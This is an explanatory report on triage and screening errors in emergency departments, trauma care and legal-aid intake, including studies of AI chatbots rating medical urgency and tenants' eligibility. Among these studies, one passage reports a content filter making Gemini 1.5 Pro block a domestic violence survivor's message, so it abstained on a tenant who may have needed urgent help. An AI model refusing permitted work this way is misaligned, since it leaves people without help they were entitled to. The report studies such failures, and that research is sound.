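The fourth policy assumes that half of the qualified tenants whom the office denied come back later, and it counts the delay as a harm of 5 for each of them. For a tenant with a Friday deadline, the delay could be nearly as harmful as a denial, so a right to reopen the case the following week would be almost useless.

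Sending one reminder nearly halves the cost of the strict rule. The last policy has the lowest cost because a person has to read only 100 files. It resembles the laws that require a person to approve an insurer's denials. If no one is available to read those files, accepting them all brings the total to 360, still well below the cost of denying them.

Reminders work only if they reach people. GAO reports that Maryland looked for the zip codes with the most procedural removals from Medicaid and found a high rate among Hispanic residents in parts of the Washington suburbs. The state then increased its outreach there on Spanish-language radio. GAO gives no figures on whether this helped.

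Food aid agencies can already leave a case pending, without a decision, when a household misses the deadline for proof. The applicant keeps their place and doesn't have to apply again, but they get nothing in the meantime, and the case can stay pending indefinitely unless somebody has to check it by a set date.

Reopening a denied case helps most if the applicant keeps the original filing date. That date can determine how much back pay someone receives, whether they met a deadline and where they stand in a queue. The immigration applicants won the right to keep their original dates in their settlement. Montana gives people 90 days after a procedural removal from Medicaid to have the decision reconsidered.

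States can also let people declare that they meet a requirement instead of documenting it, as Nebraska does for some Medicaid enrollees. This makes false claims easier, so it works best when the agency can check a sample of the declarations against other records.

On November 13, 2026, CMS, the agency that oversees Medicaid, gave states the option of waiting until July 2027 to remove people under the new work requirement. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that states must still check whether people meet the requirement, but can suspend denials and removals of otherwise eligible people who haven't proved it. A state that takes this option could follow up with a random sample of the people who sent no proof to find out how many were working.

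## Undertriage in emergency medicine

Emergency departments sort patients on incomplete information but turn no one away. Because doctors go on to examine and treat these patients, the department's records later show whether each was given the right priority. Emergency medicine is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can count how often screeners underestimate someone's need for help.

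### How nurses handle doubt

The triage nurse uses the four questions to assign one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention at once is level 1, and one who is at high risk, newly confused or in severe distress is level 2. For everyone else, the level depends on how many kinds of resources the nurse expects they will need. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Someone with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3. Someone with a sore ankle who needs an X-ray and crutches is level 4, because crutches don't count as a resource. If the patient has worrying vital signs, such as an adult heart rate above 100 beats a minute, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

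Several rules in the Emergency Nurses Association's handbook favour the more urgent level when there is doubt. A patient qualifies for level 2 without a diagnosis if their condition could easily get worse or their symptoms suggest something that needs quick treatment. The vital signs check is meant to catch patients whose first rating was too low. A baby in the first 28 days of life with a temperature above 38°C gets at least level 2, whatever else the nurse finds.

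The nurse can also change a rating if the patient's condition changes during the wait. But the handbook warns against lowering a rating because the department is crowded, even though colleagues sometimes press nurses to do so. The rating should describe the patient's risk, and how to use the available beds is a separate decision. Similarly, a legal aid office with a backlog might raise its cutoff for accepting tenants, but the backlog is no reason to change its estimate of a tenant's chance of qualifying.

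Nurses can give incorrect ratings even when the rules are clear. The handbook cites studies in which nurses chose the right level 59% of the time, and another in which they answered the high-risk question correctly about 43% of the time.

### Five million visits

The largest count comes from Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), who used the records of 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020 in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. A program compared the nurse's rating with what happened next. For example, it counted a visit as undertriage if a patient rated level 3 later needed a critical treatment, and as overtriage if a patient rated level 2 or 3 used fewer than two kinds of resources.

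By this measure nurses misrated 32.2% of visits, 28.9% too high and 3.3% too low. The 3.3% is a share of all visits, and few patients are critically ill, so it can be low even if nurses underrate many of those who are. Among patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses gave only 65.9% a level 1 or 2. The rest joined the queue at level 3 or below, including stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but were rated level 4. In the invented example of 1,000 tenants, a low overall error rate hid many wrongful denials for the same reason.

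The 3.3% also includes many errors that probably did little harm. For example, a level 5 patient who had a single X-ray counts as undertriaged. Sax and colleagues therefore counted the more serious errors separately. About 1.1% of all visits had serious undertriage, and about 7% had serious overtriage, where a patient rated level 2 or 3 used no resources.

All of these figures rely on hindsight. A nurse who made the best possible decision from a two-minute conversation still counts as wrong if the patient's condition turned out to be different. The program also couldn't reliably detect pain or distress, so a patient in severe pain who rightly got level 2 but needed only one kind of treatment counts as overtriaged. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* that researchers have no agreed way to measure triage accuracy.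 Published rates of mistriage range from 14.5% to 33%, and some of that variation must come from differences in how studies define it.

Some of the undertriage looks avoidable, though. The most common critical drug among underrated level 3 patients was concentrated sugar solution, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who got it were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, diabetes drugs that can cause that condition. Patients on these drugs were 30% more likely to be underrated than similar patients who weren't. Hospital records usually list a patient's drugs, so Sax and colleagues suggest showing the triage nurse a warning. In the terms used for the tenant, the patient's drug list was missing but obtainable, and the nurse could have got it without asking a question.

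### What a low rating costs the patient

A second study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), measured how long patients waited when nurses underrated their urgency. It covered 5,929 patients from the same hospitals who had one of three conditions: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection), or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Nurses had underrated 36.7% of them. The table gives typical times from arrival in minutes, adjusted for differences such as age, vital signs and main complaint.

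| Condition and step | Correct rating | Rating too low | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain hemorrhage: order for a head scan | 12.8 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Brain hemorrhage: order for blood pressure drugs | 85.0 | 118.3 | 33.3 |
| Brain hemorrhage: total time in the department | 142.6 | 150.3 | 7.7 |
| Aortic dissection: order for a chest scan | 37.2 | 46.1 | 8.9 |
| Aortic dissection: order for a beta-blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 | 17.6 |
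| Aortic dissection: total time in the department | 295 | 359 | 64 |

The last delay is probably the most worrying, because these patients leave the department for surgery or intensive care. Earlier studies estimated that a dissection near the heart kills 0.5% to 2% of patients for each hour after symptoms start, so an extra hour could matter a great deal, but the 2025 study didn't measure deaths. The 33-minute delay may matter less than it seems, because doctors disagree about how much lowering blood pressure helps after a brain hemorrhage, and only about half of those patients got a drug to lower it. The 7.7-minute difference could be due to chance.

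Patients with vague symptoms are easier to underrate and also harder to diagnose, so some of the delay would have happened with any rating. But the study also counts a level 2 patient who reached an operating room within an hour as underrated, because the patient should have been level 1. This puts some of the fastest-treated patients in the underrated group and makes the delays look smaller.

For the heart attack patients, a low rating changed the timing of the key tests by less than a minute. Under a standing protocol, nurses in these hospitals order a heart tracing straight away for possible heart attacks, and the typical order came within five minutes whatever the rating. So giving everyone with a certain complaint a quick, cheap test can make a rating error almost harmless. A legal aid office could similarly ask every tenant who mentions eviction for the date of any court hearing before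 it estimates anything else.

### Targets for the two errors

Trauma care is unusual in having published targets for both undertriage and overtriage. Paramedics must decide at the scene whether an injured person goes to a specialised trauma center, and the hospital must decide whether to call its trauma team. Written criteria for the first decision date from 1976, according to *Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway*. The American College of Surgeons, which sets the targets, accepted undertriage of up to 5–10% and overtriage of 30–50% in 2006, then lowered the overtriage range to 25–35% in 2014, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*. The undertriage target is now 5%. Some newer papers, such as *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems*, still give the older 50% for overtriage.

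The committee accepted the overtriage figure as necessary to keep undertriage low. *Treatment provider is most predictive of ED dismissal in minimally-injured trauma patients* calls this figure a "generous buffer". The 5% and 50% figures don't show that undertriage is ten times as bad as overtriage.

An undertriage rate of 5% and an overtriage rate of 50% may be shares of different groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people are severely injured, and paramedics fail to send five of them to the trauma center, which is 5% undertriage. Overtriage of 50% could mean that half of the patients they send have minor injuries, which is 95 people, or 19 for each severely injured person missed. It could also mean that they send half of everyone with minor injuries, which is 450 people, or 90 for each severely injured person missed.

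Even the right ratio of errors wouldn't give their relative cost. What matters for a decision is how many more people the system must overrate to avoid underrating one more. The Swiss trauma center in *Simple modification* worked this out for two of its criteria for calling the team:

| Change to the criteria | Fewer overtriaged | More undertriaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop calling the team for every car or truck passenger | 257 | 8 | 32 to 1 |
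| Call it only for a much lower level of consciousness | 28 | 9 | 3 to 1 |

If the hospital thinks that missing one severely injured patient is as bad as ten unnecessary calls, it should make the first change and reject the second. The legal aid office's ratio of five to one would lead to the same two choices. A hospital that puts the ratio above 32 should keep both criteria as they are. A hospital can't use the targets to choose, because it could meet them with either set of criteria or miss them with both.

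Many trauma systems miss severely injured patients. According to *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, a review of 21 studies found undertriage from 1% to 71.9% and overtriage from 19% to 79%. The Swiss hospital had 20% undertriage and 76% overtriage. Its undertriage would have been 4.6% if staff had applied its criteria correctly, so misapplied criteria caused much of it.

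### How overtriage harms other patients

*Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* states the usual view that overtriage doesn't directly reduce patient safety. But overtriage uses up staff and money, and it can leave an area short of ambulances, which puts other patients at risk.

The same thing happens in a waiting room. Suppose one doctor spends 15 minutes on each patient and sees the "urgent" group first, in random order. If the group contains one seriously ill patient and one other, the ill patient waits 7.5 minutes on average. If a cautious nurse has put seven others in the group, the average wait is 52.5 minutes. That is longer than most delays Sax and colleagues found for undertriaged patients. But no count of undertriage would include this case, because the nurse rated the ill patient correctly.

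Overtriage does almost no harm when an emergency department is empty. When the department is full, a rule of "when in doubt, rate higher" helps patients whose urgency is uncertain but makes everyone ranked below them wait longer. Past some point, the rule stops helping seriously ill patients as a group. The same limit applies to legal aid because its lawyers' time is also scarce.

### The ChatGPT Health test

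In January 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Their finding that it underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies got the most attention.

The researchers wrote up 30 medical situations, each in two versions, one with measurements such as lab results and one with only symptoms and history. They ran each of the 60 descriptions 16 times, changing the patient's race and gender and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer or an obstacle to getting care. That gave 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels. Half of the descriptions had a single right answer, and these are the results for them:

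| Right answer | Situations | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48% | 52% | – |

The chatbot did well on moderately severe cases and badly on the mildest and most severe ones. Missing measurements made it more cautious in the mildest cases. It sent 95% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor when it had only their symptoms, and 34% when it also had measurements.

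The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the version of the case with measurements included a blood test that pointed to failing breathing. The chatbot typically noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

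A reviewer for the journal objected that so few emergencies couldn't support such a prominent claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues then added four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across all six conditions, it underrated the emergency in 17% of responses. The reviewer also remarked that 16 nearly identical messages are not 16 separate tests if the changes hardly affect the answers.

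The instructions matter even more here because they removed most of a screener's options. The prompt restricted the chatbot to the information in the message and included the instruction "If you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose the best TRIAGE option". The chatbot could not abstain or ask whether the inhaler was still helping, so the test measured its forced guesses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their tidy descriptions made the task easier than real use, so real performance was unlikely to be better. They have a point, since people who describe their own symptoms to chatbots leave out important facts. But real users can also answer questions, which could make real use easier. The reviewer noted that OpenAI says the product is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. That is a weak defence against this test, because the uses OpenAI has described include helping people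 judge how soon to see a clinician, and its own health benchmark covers emergency referrals.

### What the replications changed

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the result came from the evaluation format. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

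Their first study used 17 new situations and seemed to show that the original test's restrictions had lowered the models' accuracy. Accuracy was 70.1% when the models got messages written the way patients write and could answer freely, compared with 63.6% under the original restrictions. The difference was much larger on an asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation rescues the models' performance.

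Fraile Navarro and colleagues now acknowledge that the second study didn't support that conclusion. This time they ran six models on the original 60 descriptions. A doctor checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency, and two language models converted the free-text answers into the four levels.

| Message and answer | Accuracy on all 60 | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
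| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free answers did not help on these cases, and they looked much worse on the emergencies, partly because the scale has no level for "today". Every free answer that counted as too low was scored as "within 24–48 hours", but many of them told the patient to be seen the same day or within hours, and to go to the emergency department if a certain sign appeared. The models doing the scoring had to round these answers down.

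Many of the free answers were also not final decisions. About 60% made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Each test ended after one message, so these questions went unanswered. A good screener might well behave this way with an incomplete case, but it would get no credit for doing so in either format.

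This doesn't prove that the advice was safe. Only one doctor reviewed the small sample of answers, rating 20 of 23 as safe. The design also can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored, since each format produced new answers. And a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis who can't measure their blood sugar may not follow a conditional plan correctly.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on smaller models, found that the answer format can raise or lower accuracy. On patient-style messages, answering freely rather than choosing a letter raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model by about 17 percentage points and lowered that of a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family by 10. In both formats, a simple classifier could distinguish emergencies from other cases equally well using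 the models' internal activations for the description. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. These models therefore seem to encode the urgency but partly lose that information when producing the answer, much as the small reasoning models detected flawed maths problems but answered them anyway.

The claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies doesn't hold in general, because it depends on requiring a letter as the answer and using a scale with a gap in it. The replication used one standard version of each emergency description, and ChatGPT Health itself underrated one of four emergencies.

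But some of the original finding remains. Under every format, models from every company rated the symptoms-only asthma case as less urgent than the official answer in most attempts. Either the models all make the same mistake or the official answer is too strict, and the doctor who checked the replication's scoring thought it was too strict. The diabetes case is harder to excuse, and adding lab results made the decisions worse. Without them, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 16 responses. With lab results that met the definition of ketoacidosis, it told the patient to wait up to 48 hours in 5 of 16 responses, and it named the condition in at least one of those 5.

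No experiment has yet let the chatbot ask questions, given it scripted answers, and scored only its final advice. Such an experiment would settle the practical question, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call its absence the most important gap in the field, including in their own work.

### Real patients

Tests on written cases can't show how often real patients get the wrong rating. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Seven models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index from the triage doctors' notes, and the researchers compared these levels with the doctors' own.

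The models' agreement scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek. *ELICITED* used the same kind of score, and its best result was close to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek chose the same level as the doctor for 59% of patients. Each of the seven models rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the doctors had.

The models could still be unsafe despite that average. GPT-5 Instant rated patients slightly too urgent on average, but when asked which ones would need a hospital bed, it identified fewer than a quarter of those whom doctors admitted. It would have sent most of the sickest patients home. An office that checks only whether its screener leans towards caution could miss the same problem.

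The comparison was unequal because doctors consulted a senior colleague when they were unsure, while the models had no such option. The prompt required them to give a triage level, a clinic and an admission decision for every patient. The models also couldn't see the patient. Some records had no vital signs, mostly those of patients who were clearly not very ill, so a blank was evidence of a mild case. A model that didn't know about this hospital practice could easily misread the blank.

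The scores also leave out unusable answers, such as a clinic that doesn't exist. DeepSeek gave the most, for 3,794 patients (9.6%), so its agreement score covers only about 90% of the patients. A real department would have needed someone to rate the others. The study measured agreement with doctors, but the doctor's level may also be wrong, and the study has no data on what happened to patients whom a model would have rated differently.

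Tools that patients already use before contacting a doctor have even less evidence behind them. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that followed real patients as they used such tools. They found four, all testing tools that follow fixed rules. No study of a language model met the criteria, so the review can't show how well chatbots triage patients.

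Undertriage in these studies ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies that reported those two figures defined it differently. The 2% comes from a Canadian study that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. The 17.2% comes from a Finnish study that counted advice less urgent than a nurse's, which occurred in 151 of 877 cases. The Finnish study also classed 97.6% of the advice as safe, so at least 130 of the 151 undertriaged cases met its definition of safe, and a developer could truthfully advertise the same tool with either percentage. None of the four studies formally measured actual harm, and the Dutch study compared the tool's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of its 4,456 users.

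### Why a low rating is not a denial

A hospital can still correct its mistake after rating a patient too low, but a tenant whom a legal aid office turns away may never hear from the office again. While the patient is in the hospital, a nurse can change the rating, a routine test can reveal the problem, and a doctor will eventually see the patient. Injured people whom paramedics take to the wrong hospital can also be transferred later. *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients* reports that 26% of patients at major Swiss trauma centers had first been admitted elsewhere.

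The harm caused by a given error rate depends on how many errors are corrected in time. Suppose a hospital and a legal aid office each underrate 5% of the people who need their help. If the hospital catches nine in ten of its errors before they do lasting harm, 0.5% of those patients suffer it. If only one in ten wrongly denied tenants comes back in time, 4.5% of qualified tenants lose the help for good. These numbers are invented, but because uncorrected errors can differ this much, a legal aid office can't assume that the trauma target of 5% is strict enough.

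A hospital's mistake is sometimes harder to correct than a wrongly rejected request for help from a tenant. Someone with a torn aorta can die during the extra hour of waiting, while a tenant with three weeks until a hearing has time to try another office. The tenant with the Friday deadline, like the patient, has little time for a mistake to be corrected.

A health chatbot used at home is closer to the legal aid office than to the hospital, because its users are not waiting in a queue where a nurse will walk past an hour later. If it tells someone to wait two days, nobody checks on them unless they ask again. Ramaswamy and colleagues give this as a reason to test such products on emergencies even though most users have minor problems.

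Hospitals can also measure their errors in a way that legal aid offices can't. Sax and colleagues could count underrated patients because the departments treated nearly everyone, whatever their rating. They had to leave out people who left before a clinician saw them. Some of those people may have left because a low rating meant a long wait, and the 3.3% excludes any who were seriously ill. In a legal aid office, everyone the screener turns away is missing from the records in the same way.

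## Screening applicants for legal aid

Legal aid intake in the United States often happens by phone. At the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, a California office that handles many evictions, an intake worker first asks about citizenship or immigration status, household size, income, address and the type of problem, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025). Callers who pass these checks answer more detailed questions, such as when the eviction notice arrived. The interview takes 20 to 30 minutes and can lead to a clinic appointment, a lawyer's advice or a referral to another organisation.

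A program can easily check an income or an address. The changing local rules about which legal problems qualify are harder to automate, partly because applying them takes judgment, for example about how severe a repair problem is. Of the four Missouri programs that Steenhuis and Westermann worked with, one listed 12 grounds for taking a housing case, while another took "all landlord tenant disputes". When the researchers applied the rules of three programs to the same 16 invented tenants, eight clearly qualified in eastern Missouri, eight in mid-Missouri and two in Kansas City.

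The offices funded by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) turn away 49% of eligible applicants for lack of resources, or 1.8 million people a year, according to LSC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The 49% may be out of date, since LSC found in 2022 that offices couldn't serve nearly half of eligible people. Of the people the offices help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or brief services. The offices have reported losing over 30% of their funding from other sources since 2023, according to Law360's *LSC Decries House Subcommittee's Proposed Budget Cut*. A better screener can't prevent these denials, because the offices don't have enough lawyers.

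### Eight models and sixteen tenants

Steenhuis and Westermann built a tool that lets tenants check whether they are likely to qualify for legal aid before they join the phone queue. Ordinary code checks the tenant's location and the legal requirements. A language model then reads the office's rules and the tenant's description of the problem. It can reply that the tenant qualifies, that they don't, or with a question, up to ten questions in total.

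To test the model's first reply, the researchers wrote the 16 tenants' stories with ChatGPT's help and decided the right response under each of three programs' rules. That gave 48 pairs of a tenant and a program. The right response was to accept in 18 pairs, deny in 25 and ask in five. Eight models judged every pair, making 384 judgments. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the results are mainly of historical interest. These counts follow from the published error rates:

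| Right response | Judgments | Correct | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 144 | 134 | Asking (7) |
| Deny | 200 | 88 | Asking (76) |
| Ask | 40 | 25 | Accepting (at least 13) |

Altogether, the models asked 83 needless questions, wrongly accepted applicants 49 times and wrongly denied them three times. A denial would have been wrong in 184 of the judgments, so the wrongful-denial rate was 1.6%. GPT-4o-mini made two of the wrongful denials and GPT-4-turbo made one.

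The rate is low partly because most of the models seldom denied anyone. The six models with no wrongful denials turned away only 35% of the tenants they should have turned away. GPT-4-turbo turned away 76% of them but made one wrongful denial. An office comparing these models would need to know both the wrongful denial rate and the share of ineligible tenants turned away, just as it needs to know the coverage of a system that abstains.

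Using the illustrative losses from the example of the tenant with the Friday deadline, the three wrongful denials total 60, at 20 each. The 83 needless questions total 8.3 if each counts as 0.1, and would outweigh the wrongful denials only if each counted as more than about 0.7. The 49 wrongful acceptances are the largest loss, at 196, if each wastes a lawyer's time and counts as 4. If each only leads to an unnecessary interview and counts as 1, they total 49.

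Of the 83 needless questions, 76 went to tenants who didn't qualify, so an office that denied everyone who failed to answer would lose few qualified tenants because of them. But the experiment recorded only the models' first replies, so it doesn't show whether they made the right decision after asking.

Each model had only 23 chances to wrongly deny a tenant, which is too few to establish that any of them is safe. A model that wrongly denies tenants in 10% of such cases would still have about a 9% chance of making no errors in 23. The test also provides little evidence about incomplete cases, because asking was the right response in only five pairs. The models failed to ask in 15 of the 40 judgments on those pairs.

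Some of the researchers' answers were wrong too. GPT-4-turbo disagreed with them on nine pairs, and in two of these it correctly applied a Kansas City rule they had overlooked, which says that the risk of eviction is enough to qualify. One of the tenants had a support animal and a landlord who was threatening eviction. The researchers had marked both pairs "deny" and left those labels in the scores. Correcting them would raise GPT-4-turbo's score from 39 to 41 out of 48. But any other model that denied those tenants was scored as correct, so the real number of wrongful denials may be higher than three.

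GPT-4-turbo made six genuine errors. For example, it missed a rule that deposit disputes in mid-Missouri must involve more than $300, and it didn't recognise that a dispute about a support animal can be disability discrimination. A content filter made Gemini 1.5 Pro block a message from a domestic violence survivor whose landlord wouldn't renew the lease after a call to the police, so the model abstained on a tenant who may have needed help urgently.

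Stanford Legal Design Lab's account of the study gives an accuracy of about 84%, which is too high. That figure matches the share of GPT-4-turbo's acceptances that were right (its precision). The model gave the right response to 81% of the pairs, compared with 64% for the eight models together. The researchers had refined the instructions using GPT-4-turbo, which probably gave it an advantage over the others.

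In a separate test, Steenhuis and Westermann played tenants who revealed their circumstances a little at a time, and a managing attorney at one of the programs reviewed the 11 conversations. The attorney judged the result correct in eight (73%) but thought the tool had missed useful questions in 63%, and still gave it full marks for overall satisfaction. These findings are compatible because the tool only had to establish whether a tenant met the minimum requirements, while a supervising attorney wants enough detail to decide whether to take the case. But three wrong results in 11 is a lot, and one reviewer's opinion of 11 staged conversations is weak evidence.

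By April 2025, the tool had been live for about six weeks as an optional feature on a Missouri tenants' website, and each conversation cost around five cents. It predicts whether tenants qualify for legal aid, and they can still phone the office whatever the result. But a tenant who reads that they probably don't qualify may decide not to spend hours on hold. If the prediction is wrong, that tenant loses the help just as if the office had denied them, and the office has no record of an application.

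### A screener that cannot deny

In 2024 and 2025, the San Bernardino office and a team of Stanford students designed a chatbot that leaves every denial to staff. It asks fixed questions about topics such as income, then asks the applicant to describe the problem and follows up with more questions. Staff receive a summary and the full transcript. If the applicant seems not to qualify, or eligibility is unclear, the chatbot flags the case for staff to check.

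The students tested the chatbot on 16 invented cases and compared its eligibility assessments with those of a law student or attorney. The assessments matched in about 90% of the cases, and the chatbot never turned away an eligible applicant. In one case, the applicant's income was slightly over the limit, but a disability might have qualified them for an exception. The chatbot noted the income and passed the case to staff.

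The chatbot made no wrongful denials, but this shows little because its designers had removed its ability to deny applicants. Whether staff make the right decision from its summary matters more. In a case involving both an eviction and mold, the summary left out a possible claim about the mold. A reviewer who reads only the summary could miss a reason to take such a case, although the transcript would still contain it.

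Because staff check every case, any time saved comes from shorter interviews. The chatbot took 5 to 10 minutes to interview people playing applicants, compared with about 15 for a typical phone interview. If checking the result takes a worker five minutes, that worker can handle three times as many applicants, but most of that gain disappears if the worker has to phone applicants to confirm the facts.

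An early version of the chatbot also asked redundant questions, such as whether there was a court date after the applicant had already given the hearing date. The office's full screening has 114 questions, so avoiding repetition matters, especially for a tenant with a deadline only days away.

### Pilots in 2025 and 2026

A later Stanford project shows why designers might stop an AI screener from rejecting applicants. Hagan and Al Haider (2026), in *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report*, describe a phone system that students built with a legal aid office for a housing hotline. The first version could tell callers they didn't qualify at the end of the call. In testing, people who sensed that the system was about to reject them began giving false answers. The students replaced the rejection with a provisional note for staff, which removed much of the reason to lie.

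The students tested the system on simulated callers and then on volunteers. When the office's paralegals tried it, they found faults that the earlier tests had missed, including a broken Spanish version and a caller rejected too early. As of summer 2026, none of the class's five tools, including this one, was ready for the public.

Another team in the class tested a tool that looks for legal defects in eviction notices. Hagan and Al Haider report that two experienced reviewers disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the model. If eligibility decisions are similar, a screener that agrees with one expert 90% of the time could be as good as a second expert, or it could share the first one's mistakes. An office should therefore have two people label its test cases independently before it evaluates the software.

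The most detailed test of a screening tool's questions looked at the Oregon State Bar's referral tool, which works out which kind of lawyer an applicant needs. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) tested it on 200 short requests written for the study, each missing one fact that should change the answer. The tool asked a question that would bring out the missing fact in 138 cases (69%). It did so in 19 of the 20 disputes where that fact showed whether the applicant was a tenant or a landlord.

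It did so in only 2 of 20 domestic violence cases. In one example, a person asks for advice on separating from a partner and doesn't mention that the partner has cut off their access to money. Experts recommend asking about violence in every family law interview, so a fixed question would probably work better here than relying on the model to think of one.

After receiving the missing fact, the tool chose the expected category in 90 of the 138 cases. It corrected 18 wrong answers but changed four right answers to wrong ones. In most of the other 48 cases, it had the deciding fact but didn't use it properly. Steenhuis and Harvey used simulated applicants who always answered relevant questions, so real applicants would probably supply less information.

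Less information is available about the other pilots. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way* describes a conference session with staff from Virginia, Oregon and Mid-Missouri. In Virginia, seven paralegals and two attorneys handle about 18,000 calls a year, and callers wait up to two hours. Citizen Portal's *Virginia Legal Aid Society pilots voice-based AI intake after $900,000 gift* (2026) and *Mid Missouri Legal Services uses AI to classify online intake* (2026) add details, but software wrote both summaries from a recorded panel and they may contain mistakes. *Meet L.E.S.L.Y., the Pro Bono Center's Innovative AI Concierge* (Conrad, 2026) describes a phone assistant in Washington, D.C., where most callers used to reach voicemail.

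| Project | What the AI does | Who decides on eligibility | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Interviews callers and recommends where to send them | Staff review the recommendation | Not yet live in January 2026 |
| Mid-Missouri | Identifies the legal problem in an online form; applicants can opt out or correct it | Staff; the AI is not meant to affect the decision | Trial with partner groups from October 2025 |
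| Washington, D.C. | Gives information and directs callers to services | The AI doesn't judge cases | Launching in phases in fall 2026 |
| Stanford housing hotline | Interviews callers and notes whether they seem eligible | Staff | Prototype in summer 2026 |

None of these accounts includes data on what happened to applicants. The Virginia office plans to survey callers about their experience, but that wouldn't show how many qualified people the office had turned away. The Missouri, San Bernardino and Oregon results all come from invented cases.

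*Innovating for Access* (Behnke, 2026), a report published by Duke's law school in March, surveys the field. It draws on 27 interviews with legal aid staff, technology vendors and other experts, according to RAILS (2026), a network for responsible AI in legal services. The interviews can help an office plan a project, but they can't establish how often screening tools wrongly deny people.

### What legal help changes

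The harm from wrongly denying an applicant depends on how much legal help would have changed the outcome. Comparing people who had lawyers with people who didn't is misleading, because lawyers choose their clients and more determined people are more likely to find a lawyer. Several legal aid providers with more applicants than they could serve have therefore let researchers randomly choose which applicants were offered help.

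In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak reported a trial involving appeals over unemployment benefits. Harvard law students offered to represent some claimants and not others. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, and it delayed the decisions. However, most claimants in both groups won, and many of those without an offer found a representative elsewhere. The trial therefore measured the effect of an offer from one provider, which is smaller than the effect of having a lawyer instead of none.

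Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy then studied evictions in two Massachusetts courts. Tenants in the comparison groups could get limited help, such as instructions on filling in court forms or a lawyer for the day. In the district court, about two-thirds of tenants who were offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In the housing court, the researchers found no significant difference. One explanation they suggested is that the provider in the district court had screened applicants carefully for cases in which a lawyer could make a difference.

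Evidence from New York City also suggests that lawyers help tenants. In a randomized trial published by Carroll Seron and colleagues in 2001, tenants offered a lawyer had far fewer judgments and eviction warrants against them. The city later introduced free lawyers for tenants one group of zip codes at a time. Michael Cassidy and Janet Currie used this gradual rollout to compare similar tenants and found that having a lawyer made an eviction order less likely.

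An office could use such results to estimate the harm of a wrongful denial. Suppose losing a home does 60 units of harm. If full representation raises a tenant's chance of staying by about 33 percentage points, as in the district court, a wrongful denial does about 20 units of harm on average, the figure used for the tenant with the Friday deadline. If representation raises that chance by only five percentage points, a wrongful denial does 3 units of harm on average. An office without reviewers should then deny this tenant, because denying does 1.2 units of harm on average and accepting does 2.4.

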